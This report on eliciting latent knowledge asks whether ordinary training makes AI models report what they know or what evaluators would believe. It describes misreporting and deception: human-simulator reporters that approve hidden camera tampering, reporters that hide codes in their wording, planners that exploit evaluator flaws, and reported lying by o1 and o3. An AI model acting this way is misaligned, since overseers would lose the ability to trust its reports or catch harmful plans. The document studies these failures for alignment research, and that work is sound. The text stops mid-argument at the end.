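# Will AI models report what they know by default? The case for honest reporting under ordinary training

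## The question: will a model say what it knows or what people would believe?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Researchers still discuss the problem in the form that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC looks for training methods that would keep working however capable models become.

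The difficulty comes from how models learn. Developers train a neural network by giving it examples, scoring its outputs with a number called the loss, and adjusting its internal parameters in small steps that lower the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. When the task is answering questions, the answers in the training data usually come from people. A model can lower the loss either by stating the facts or by working out what a person would have written, and both methods score the same as long as those people are right. The two methods give different answers later, on questions where the model knows more than the people do.

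Many machine-learning researchers nonetheless expect that ordinary training will usually produce honest answers. This report calls that the "default claim". It has been stated much less carefully than the worry it opposes, and people who seem to agree on it often believe rather different things.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and moving parts. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to operate the machinery, so they build an AI system to do it. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches over many action sequences and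 executes one whose predicted footage this model rates highly.

People can follow some of these plans step by step, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake then rates as well as one that protects it. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The rater sees a safe diamond and approves, so training moves the system toward helping thieves tape up photographs. This happens without the thief fooling the AI, because people are rating the footage.

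ARC doesn't object to extra cameras, but a capable enough planner might defeat those too. Owners who must keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system are also already in danger.

Fortunately, the missing information is probably inside the system. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with it, then the tampering has to appear somewhere in the predictor's computation. ARC therefore proposes adding a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's work of figuring out what is going on but answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

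### Two reporters with the same score

Training the reporter requires questions with reliable answers. ARC suggests putting the vault under the control of a weak AI whose plans a person can follow completely. This AI may still sometimes tamper with the camera, but clumsily enough that the people watching would notice.

This could produce two different reporters. The direct translator reads the predictor's beliefs and states them in human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space, while people think in terms like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and answers with the human description that covers them. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the footage, and gives that as its answer, without using the predictor's beliefs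 about the diamond.

In an easy training case, the weak AI leaves a door open and a robber carries off the diamond in full view. The predictor's internal picture has the diamond in the robber's pack, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. A person watching would say the same, so the human simulator does too. Both answers match the label in the training data.

A hard case arises after training, when the strong AI considers a plan in which a robber takes the diamond and leaves a flawless image of it in front of the camera. The predictor's picture again has the diamond in the robber's pack, and the direct translator again answers that it is gone. But a person watching would see a diamond on a pedestal, so the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The plan then rates well because it fools people, which is the problem the planner had at the start.

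The direct translator computes some function T(q, z) of the question q and the predictor's internal picture z. The human simulator computes H(q, v, a) from the question, the predicted footage v and the actions a. On the training set, people answer correctly and the predictor understands what is happening, so T(q, z) = H(q, v, a) = the label for every item. Both reporters therefore have a loss of zero, and further checking on that set can't separate them. If people make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator has a strictly lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes. ARC mostly sets such errors aside, since the problem arises without them.

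Christiano and colleagues conclude from this only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They call the good outcome "prima facie plausible", reasoning that the predictor has to build up an understanding of the situation anyway, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They reject the method because they want one for which nobody can construct a plausible failure, which is a much higher standard than working in practice.

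### The naive training strategy

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had described the same recipe without the vault in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A developer trains one model both to do a task, say making money, and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 into the developer's account. For the second part, the developer trains on questions that people can answer reliably and hopes the model stays honest on all the others. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy.

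He wants the model to answer questions well, drawing on whatever knowledge it uses to do the task well. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, it should mention the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that the executives have been in long talks, it should mention the talks. He is not asking it to explain its decisions, which is a separate problem.

A model that meets this requirement follows what Christiano calls the intended policy. The alternative is the instrumental policy, which gives good answers only because they lower the loss. The simplest example is the human simulator, which applies when the loss measures agreement with human answers. The term also covers other losses. If a developer switched to another loss, the model might learn to game that one, and its answers would then be bad wherever people cannot tell a good answerer from a bad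 one. Christiano wrote that he had traditionally avoided the naive strategy, largely because he feared it would produce an instrumental policy.

### Which questions count

ARC limits itself to "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that already make sense to the person asking and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. "Is the diamond in the room?" is one such question. Narrow elicitation doesn't include explaining a concept that no human has or ruling on a borderline case. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong.

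ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "know." Its informal criteria are roughly that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the model does its task better because of that feature. A predictor that foresees the fake image clearly meets both. Other cases are less clear, but ARC replies that existing methods fail on the clear ones.

A model that thinks in unfamiliar terms should still answer narrow questions truthfully. ARC imagines an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no notion of a lasting object. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat in a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because people explain why the chair looks the same by saying it is the same chair. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike, "nothing has happened to it" is false, whatever terms the AI thinks in. But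 if Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in Bob's brain cause him to say "7", ARC would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because people had no more detailed explanation of his choice that the machines could make false.

ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. If it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Limiting the default claim to narrow questions makes it much easier to defend, because its defenders only have to show that ordinary training produces honest answers to plain questions.

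### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

A model is accurate when its beliefs match the truth, honest when its statements match its beliefs, and truthful when its statements match the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying in language models, scores accuracy and honesty separately, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. If a robber has fooled the predictor itself, a direct translator will report that the diamond is safe, and this report will be honest but false.

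Astral Codex Ten imagines the reverse failure in a language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The same model calls this a superstition when someone asks outright whether it is true, so ignorance does not explain the first answer. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is about failures of this type, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, accordingly define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world.

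On *MASK*, models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs, but they did not reliably lie less when a prompt pressured them to lie. This is evidence against expecting models to become more honest simply through scale, though a model that lies under pressure might still answer a neutral question honestly.

*The MASK Benchmark* establishes a model's belief by asking for it with a different prompt, so a human simulator that gave the same popular but false answer to both prompts would pass as honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. A good honesty score is therefore only as informative as the method used to find out what the model believes.

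### Who holds the default claim, and how strongly

The weak form of the default claim is that ordinary training plus modest care produces honest reports from models near today's level of ability. The strong form is that this holds at any level of ability. "Ordinary training" here means learning from large amounts of text, followed by further training on example answers and human feedback. Both forms are average-case claims about the situations that realistic training is likely to produce, so failure is possible even if they are true.

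The main evidence for how common this optimism was comes from Christiano. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he reported an impression, not based on a survey, that "a large fraction of optimists" expected smart enough models to generalize in the intended way. Their view is slightly weaker than the default claim, because they expected to find *some* strategy that worked, not necessarily the naive one.

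ARC's report attributes two beliefs to people who are generally optimistic about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). One is that ELK will be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent AI, perhaps because training on questions people are confident about will generalize to harder ones. That generalization claim is the strong form, although ARC allows that some other practical method might make ELK easy instead. The other belief is that ELK will eventually be a problem for superintelligent systems, but that people can first use weaker ones, supervised on pieces of work that humans can understand, to find a lasting solution. This second belief requires at most the weak form.

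Jan Leike's position is close to the second belief. Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, gave five reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022):

- Language models arrive with a great deal of knowledge about human values, and early experiments in training them had gone well.
- The goal can be modest: a system good enough to help with alignment research.
- Evaluating work is easier than producing it.
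- Researchers can measure progress and iterate.
- Language models will become capable enough to do useful research.

Only part of this concerns honest reporting. The relevant evidence is the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between the flaws a model can recognize in an answer and the flaws it points out when asked for criticism. A large gap would mean that the model knows of flaws it doesn't mention. OpenAI's researchers found a surprisingly small gap, and then struggled to produce a clean example of the problem even in tasks they had designed for the purpose. Leike asked why the problem of eliciting latent knowledge was so hard to demonstrate if it was so large, and concluded that the hardest obstacles to alignment probably lay elsewhere.

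This is evidence for the weak form but does little to support the strong one. The models were not superhuman at the task, and the discriminator learned from labeled examples, so the flaws it could detect were mostly of kinds that people could label. Leike also found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew. Leike did not propose relying on the naive strategy, saying that depending on generalization without evaluating the results would be "flying blind" and that highly capable systems should always face some chance of supervision. If a model had a correct hunch that it could not support with evidence, Leike would have people discard the work and accept the loss.

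By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic than ever, as *Alignment is not solved* explains. Several earlier models that had gone through heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) had behaved badly. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. Leike was nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about it. Later models scored much better in automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and Leike credits fairly simple interventions for the improvement. This record is consistent with the weak form as long as the wording includes "modest care", because some of these models were plainly not honest without it. Leike calls alignment an unsolved problem for systems whose actions people can no longer understand, and describes current work as being "on easy mode".

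Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, draws a similar line between current and future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. In September 2026, CBS News quoted Hubinger as saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Both remarks are about alignment as a whole, so they count against the strong form only indirectly, because a system with dangerous aims could still, in principle, answer honestly about where the diamond is.

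## What a worst-case counterexample proves

ARC's case against the naive strategy comes from a game that its researchers play on paper. A builder proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a breaker looks for situations in which they fail. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as the naive one.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which spells out how the predictor works inside and how the people labeling the data reason.
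3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can object that the scenario is implausible, and can demand further details in the hope of finding a contradiction.

If the objection holds, the breaker must come up with another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

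The two SmartVault reporters came from a round of this game that the breaker won. In the next round, the builder tries better labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, the observer, and then labels the data. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets this item wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

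The breaker answers with a better imitator, a reporter that still reasons only in human concepts but checks all 100 weaknesses. It matches every label but fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect that no person understands. The builder can use AI assistants to teach the operator more physics, but the breaker can then suppose that the teaching would take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did. ARC counts that as a loss for the builder, because it wants methods that need only slightly more computing power than ordinary training.

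### A possibility with no probability attached

The rules favor the breaker. In ARC's usual test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables and the probabilities that connect them. ARC expects real models to be much messier than this. But the case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so ARC rejects any strategy that fails in it, "regardless of how likely that is". ARC does ignore a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it answers "banana", because it expects realistic regularization (adjustments to training that favor simpler solutions) to rule that out.

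ARC wants a strategy that produces a direct translator in every plausible world. A counterexample describes a plausible world in which the strategy may produce something else. That is enough to show that the strategy doesn't meet ARC's target, but it doesn't refute the default claim, which is only that the strategy usually produces an honest reporter.

To estimate risk from a counterexample, we would also need to know how often real predictors resemble the test case, and how often training picks the bad reporter when they do. ARC's argument is equally valid whether these rates are high or low. If they were 20% and 50%, this kind of failure would occur in 10% of training runs. If they were 0.1% and 10%, it would occur in one run in 10,000.

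The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered money for strategies that could survive every existing counterexample, says that these worst-case situations "may or may not come up in practice". Entrants still had to handle all the difficulties at once. Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones could be arbitrarily complex, the predictor could be arbitrarily large, and after successful tampering there might be no further action that would reveal anything wrong.

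The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, but some counterexamples assumed much more than others. Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. A bad reporter could score well by hiding a code in its phrasing, which ARC thought would essentially always be possible. If the builder blocks that channel, the reporter could instead hide the code in invented answers about facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC called this a substantive additional pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to the proposals that could be broken only by making it. Both counterexamples count as wins for the breaker, but someone interested in the average case should worry much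 less about the second.

Another family of proposals resembles a view that ARC describes as common among machine-learning researchers, that a model that learns honesty early will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually develops a second, very different way of predicting. The new way has little influence at first, but a direct translator immediately needs a complete new translation for it. If that translation is complex enough, simulating a person is easier for the new part, and the reporter ends up honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge. This could happen, but ARC gives no evidence on how often neural networks develop this way, and the optimistic view depends on it being rare.

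### What ARC would do in practice

ARC thought honest generalization was plausible from the start, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. ARC also described what it would do if someone gave it a powerful AI and very little time to prepare.

They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and then fails is probably imitating people in some way, so if one reporter raises an alarm that a person would not have raised, people should believe it even when the other reporters disagree. This approach needs only one reporter to flag each problem, but it stops working if developers reward any reporter for alarming answers or for disagreeing for its own sake.

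Some contest entrants proposed nearly the opposite rule, which keeps the reporters that agree with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that agreement can help only if the group already contains direct translators. If training favors human simulators, a rule that rewards agreement will tend to benefit them most.

The reporters would differ in their regularizers and in their data. Some would learn from people who make different kinds of mistakes, some from a small set of extremely carefully made labels, and some from examples that are as hard as possible for a bad reporter. Where possible, ARC would withhold some of this data from the predictor, so that the predictor could not infer with certainty what the human evaluators could work out.

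ARC thought this toolkit might well work in straightforward cases, but expected it to "almost certainly" break down for large enough models that contain learned optimizers, which are search or learning processes that the trained model itself runs. For instance, a predictor might train a small model of its own to simulate how the objects in a particular room interact. Some of the system's knowledge is then inside that inner model, and getting it out requires an inner reporter, which could again be either a translator or an imitator of people. A powerful learned optimizer might also recognize inputs that could never have appeared in training and behave differently on them.

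This prediction is a judgment, not an experimental result, and the same authors wrote that they had "very little idea" how hard ELK would be for learned optimizers. The prediction matters most for the strong form of the default claim, which has to cover models of any size and internal design.

### Why ARC studies the worst case anyway

ARC's main reason is that a method that works for human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, especially if it relies on AI being unable to outsmart people, and there may be little warning. Christiano observes in *My research methodology* that most techniques for avoiding severe misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how this changes with scale. He wanted algorithms that would work however those facts turn out.

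Working with counterexamples also lets researchers check many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and study failures that current models are too weak to show. Experimenters can use even an unlikely counterexample to decide what to measure. For example, if a reporter is a human simulator, it should make errors where people make them.

These are good reasons to do the research, but they aren't evidence that the naive strategy fails. The Alignment Research Center's later agenda is closer to the question of whether models report what they know by default, because it would estimate a frequency, which the original game did not. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

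### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues stated ARC's informal argument mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which represent a situation as variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are chance events, some are an agent's decisions, and some are the rewards it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

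One of their examples is an AI that reads three measurements, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine (Y) affects the measurements, but nobody records it. Since the developers can't observe Y, they can't directly reward an answer about sunshine for being true, and the diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward.

The agent has its own model of the world, which gives it probabilities P_A. If o is everything the agent has observed, then answering "y" to a question about Y is honest when

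P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

The honest answer is the agent's best guess. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest in every possible situation. It counts as robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

The theorem also involves an evaluator, who rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's guess is an "evaluation simulator", and ARC's human simulator is the case where the evaluator is a person. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make one in some other situation. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead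 of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator believes. As with the two SmartVault reporters, both goals call for the same behavior in training. An agent that skillfully pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Outside training, it repeats the evaluator's mistakes. For example, an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels could approve a program whose bug is too subtle for the engineer to find.

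The authors conclude that no strategy based on feedback about behavior alone produces an honest agent "with certainty", so a strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem. The theorem confirms that ARC's counterexample is coherent, at least where the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, as the authors assume. It doesn't show how often the failure happens.

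The paper also gives a positive result, using the example of a football referee. The referee can't see whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. After the match, an infallible video check rewards the referee for every correct call. The referee's best policy is to report whatever seems most likely, which is the honest answer even when the linesmen were wrong. So correct feedback rewards honesty, even though the people giving it never see the agent's beliefs. Occasional random mistakes in the feedback may do no harm, because the agent can't predict them.

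Predictable mistakes by the evaluator are more serious. If the agent's best guess in training about what the evaluator will say sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth, every agent that earns the highest possible reward answers dishonestly in those cases. This second theorem does not need the indifference assumption, and human labels very probably contain predictable mistakes.

Still, it covers only agents that get all the available reward, and it defines an agent as dishonest if even one of its answers is dishonest. A real model could copy its labelers' favorite misconception and still report honestly on the diamond. ARC also expected that if training favors the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it would still do so when the labels contain few enough mistakes. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the honest reporter, ARC thought an error rate well below one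 in 10,000 would be acceptable. That is demanding, but ARC thought it was achievable with care.

### Is real training indifferent?

A skeptic can reply that gradient descent, like every training process, has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The "banana" reporter, for example, fits all the data from before 2022, but nobody expects training to produce it. Yet the general lemma behind the theorem covers both this reporter and the evaluation simulator, because it applies to any two goals that agree in training and differ elsewhere. If training were indifferent between such goals, nobody could rely on any machine-learning system outside its training data, but people do, often successfully.

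The skeptic is right about this, but it proves less than it seems to. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either one. Indifference in this sense describes the developers' ignorance, so the condition could hold even if gradient descent strongly favored one agent, as long as the developers didn't know which one. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point informally, predicting that the AI will decide for "inscrutable AI reasons" or flip a coin.

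The skeptic has to know that training's bias rules out the evaluation simulator to escape the theorem, but only has to show that the bias usually favors the direct translator to defend the default claim. The "banana" example supports neither claim. It involves an arbitrary exception for one year, which training tends to avoid, whereas simulating a person is a coherent method that accounts for every label, including the wrong ones. The skeptic therefore needs evidence about these two reporters in particular.

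### A planner searches for the exceptions

Suppose ordinary training produces a reporter that is correct on 99.9% of plans. Computer scientists often accept guarantees of this kind. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting method that is very slow on some lists but excellent on average, but argues that a capable AI with bad goals would seek out the rare failures. In the SmartVault, this can happen without bad goals, because picking the best-rated plan favors any mistakes by the reporter that make plans look good.

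Suppose a planner considers 100,000 plans, and its reporter is wrong about 0.1% of them. Those 100 plans tamper with the camera, but the reporter calls them safe. The other 99,900 are fine. If the reporter's errors are unrelated to a plan's score, the top plan has a 0.1% chance of being bad. If the 100 missed plans are the highest-scoring ones, the top plan is always bad, even though the reporter is still 99.9% accurate.

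Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and the missed plans score two standard deviations higher than the others on average, with the same spread. The planner then chooses a bad plan a little under 60% of the time. With the same error rate and the same gap, a planner that considers only 1,000 plans, one of them missed, chooses the bad one about 12% of the time. So the same reporter could seem safe with a weak planner and fail with a stronger one.

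Whether errors and high scores go together depends on the reporter. A human simulator misses a bad plan because the plan looks fine to people, which also earns it a high score. A direct translator's occasional random errors are unrelated to the score. But sound plans can look perfect too. If 10,000 sound plans tied with the 100 missed ones for the top score, and the planner picked among them at random, it would pick a bad one only about 1% of the time. The danger is greatest when the task is so hard that faking success is easier than achieving it.

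*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the same effect with three possible answers to a prompt. A model gives answers A and B 49% of the time each, and answer C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward, which gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks useful because it correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of the model's answers. But choosing the answer with the highest reward always gives C, the worst of the three, and average quality falls from about 0.74 to 0.4.

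Experiments have found this in real systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower scores on a better one. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the best-scoring of many samples, which is very close to what the SmartVault's planner does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a 100% pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases for a system that exploited flaws in the evaluation, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline.

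Such studies use different tasks and measures, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting a universal law to their results. The studies also concern reward models and automated judges, not reporters of hidden knowledge. They are good evidence that selection finds an evaluator's flaws, but they don't show how often a reporter would have the dangerous kind.

Hard selection isn't always harmful either. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing the top scorer stays useful when extreme scores come mainly from very high quality, but further selection can become useless or harmful when they come mainly from very large errors. The amount of search also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains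 an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that a suitable imperfect goal can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

The default claim therefore has to hold for the plans a planner selects, which is harder than holding for plans on average. Selection puts little pressure on a chatbot's honesty when it answers an ordinary question, but a great deal on a powerful planner's. Ordinary testing could easily miss this difference, because checking 1,000 random plans would turn up about one error whether or not the errors were concentrated among the best-looking plans. Checking the top-ranked plans would reveal the problem only if people could tell that those plans were bad.

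## Which reporter is cheaper for training to find

When a direct translator and a human simulator fit the training data equally well, inductive bias decides which one training finds. Nobody can yet calculate that bias for a large network. Theorists instead assume that training tends to find solutions that need little information to specify, take little computation to run, or reuse parts the model already has, and they compare the two reporters on those criteria.

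### How much each reporter has to specify

A reporter's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it. A simplicity prior gives reporters with shorter descriptions a higher starting probability, which halves with each extra bit. A reporter that is 10 bits shorter than its rival therefore starts out about 1,000 times as likely, so a gap of a few hundred bits is decisive if training follows such a prior.

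The direct translator needs a map from the predictor's internal state to each human concept. The human simulator needs the concepts themselves, all the relationships between them and a procedure for drawing conclusions from the footage. This makes the translator look simpler, so Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity, for instance with weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters toward zero. A developer could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of the human model.

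ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on how complicated people's thinking is, while the translator's length can grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. Translating is fairly easy if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, harder if it represents it as molecules, and harder still if it uses atoms or physical fields. At some point, imitating a person takes fewer bits than translating.

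ARC worked through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. Imagined people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. To report the chance that an object is at some location, the translator needs the object's exact cell pattern, and it adds up the probability of every history in which that pattern appears there. The simulator works out the counts that people would see, then applies the rules by which people expect objects to behave. As objects get bigger, their patterns take proportionally more bits to describe. ARC assumes that the description of the rules grows more slowly, so for large enough objects the translator is longer than the simulator.

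ARC admits that the physics example "isn't particularly realistic" and couldn't scale forever, because the physical world is finitely complex. But it thinks translation may already be complex for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow. This counterexample threatens the strong form of the default claim more than the weak one, because it requires a predictor whose concepts are very far from ours.

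### How long each reporter takes to answer

A translator seems to run faster than a human simulator. The simulator has to run through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. ARC therefore considered penalizing reporters for the computation they use.

A larger predictor can slow the translator down too. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them, even a small computation on each one adds up. But a larger predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse, so the translator's advantage might last however large the AI becomes.

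ARC's counterexample is that inference in the human model may be easy on the training questions. The simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, and translation needs more if the predictor is large enough. Inference can't be easy in general, because the world contains problems like reading an encrypted message without the key. But a hard problem favors the translator only if the translator solves it and the simulator doesn't, and both may be unable to read an encrypted message.

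ARC found this counterexample much less discouraging than the others, and left open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a large enough advantage. But the counterexample's main assumption is quite realistic under the naive strategy, because developers choose questions that people can answer reliably, and human inference is probably easy on most of those. Ordinary training also doesn't penalize running time directly. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a reporter only has to fit its calculation into them.

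ARC also suggests that a developer could compare a reporter's answers across many situations and look for suspicious patterns. For example, a human simulator would report tampering in a scene where it is obvious and deny it in a nearly identical scene where it is hidden. To avoid detection, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of situations, which might take more computation than answering honestly. ARC suspects that some way of cheating always exists, and that it will sometimes take little computation, but calls this argument "very far from watertight".

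### How early each reporter can answer

The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes the footage, so a reporter that depends on the finished footage is suspect. ARC considered penalizing each reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads, which is roughly like attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a network and preferring the outputs that branch off early. The penalty would also cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

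Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will notice.

In ARC's counterexample, a more careful robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still steal it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would then call the diamond safe before the predictor had worked out the theft. Training would teach this shortcut if it ever saved time on a training example without changing the answer.

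This is a rather unusual sequence of events. But ordinary training doesn't include the penalty, so the penalty's failure is weak evidence against the default claim.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest tried a related idea, limiting the reporter to a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. ARC answered that a predictor might store its beliefs as a list of sentences in an internal language, so nobody could know in advance which activations would hold a particular fact. Others wanted to compress the predictor's state until it could support answers to questions but not a reconstruction of the footage. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that itself simulates people. ARC wasn't sure the calculation was feasible, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate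 people in others. Ordinary training could easily produce such a mixture too.

### A model that already predicts people

The comparison changes if the reporter doesn't have to build its own model of people. A language model already has one, because it has learned to predict text that people wrote. Christiano argued in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) that this could make the human simulator much simpler than the translator. Both use the same model of the world, but the simulator only has to find one part of it, the answers that people put into the training set. The translator needs rules for turning the contents of that model into language, and the meanings of words involve a lot of information that can't be compressed.

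Christiano illustrated this with made-up figures. The world model takes a trillion bits, the simulator that predicts human answers takes another 1,000, and the part that answers honestly takes 10,000. The 9,000-bit difference is tiny compared with the world model, but it would be enough for a simplicity prior to select the simulator.

Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, analyzed it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). Hubinger's mimicry model treats a question as a string of characters and searches its conclusions for what a person would reply. The honest model has to interpret the question, which adds complexity. But it can also reuse the model of people that mimicry relies on. Predicting what people say requires a great deal of information about what their words mean, and the honest model could use that information to interpret the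 question. Hubinger thought this would very plausibly cancel the mimicry model's advantage, though it wouldn't give the honest model one.

Hubinger described two cases where it would fail. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, it may contain no readable account of what words mean. If it represents people's reasoning at a higher level, it will include their mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse the meanings may be to copy the mistakes too. The second case seems closer to today's language models, which learn common misconceptions and vocabulary from the same text.

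Christiano and colleagues left this kind of sharing out of their main argument because a simulator that models people by itself is a more general counterexample. But they warned against letting the reporter learn quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor, since this might favor imitation. Developers of language models do this when they train a network to predict text and then train the same network to answer questions. Reuse is therefore the most realistic of the advantages the simulator might have, though it is also the one where the translator can make up much of the difference.

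### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way for the translator to make up for its extra bits. The model would have two outputs, one for the honest answer and one for the predicted human answer. Training would, in effect, set the parameters in two stages. The first stage would set both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second would set the rest, on the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of carefully labeled questions.

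If N is the trillion bits of the world model, the first stage costs N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would normally cost N/2. But only a tiny fraction of possible human models use language correctly, about one in 2^10,000 if a random human model is as unlikely to get it right as a random translator. Requiring agreement rules out the others and so saves 10,000 bits. The total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

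which equals the cost of the simulator.

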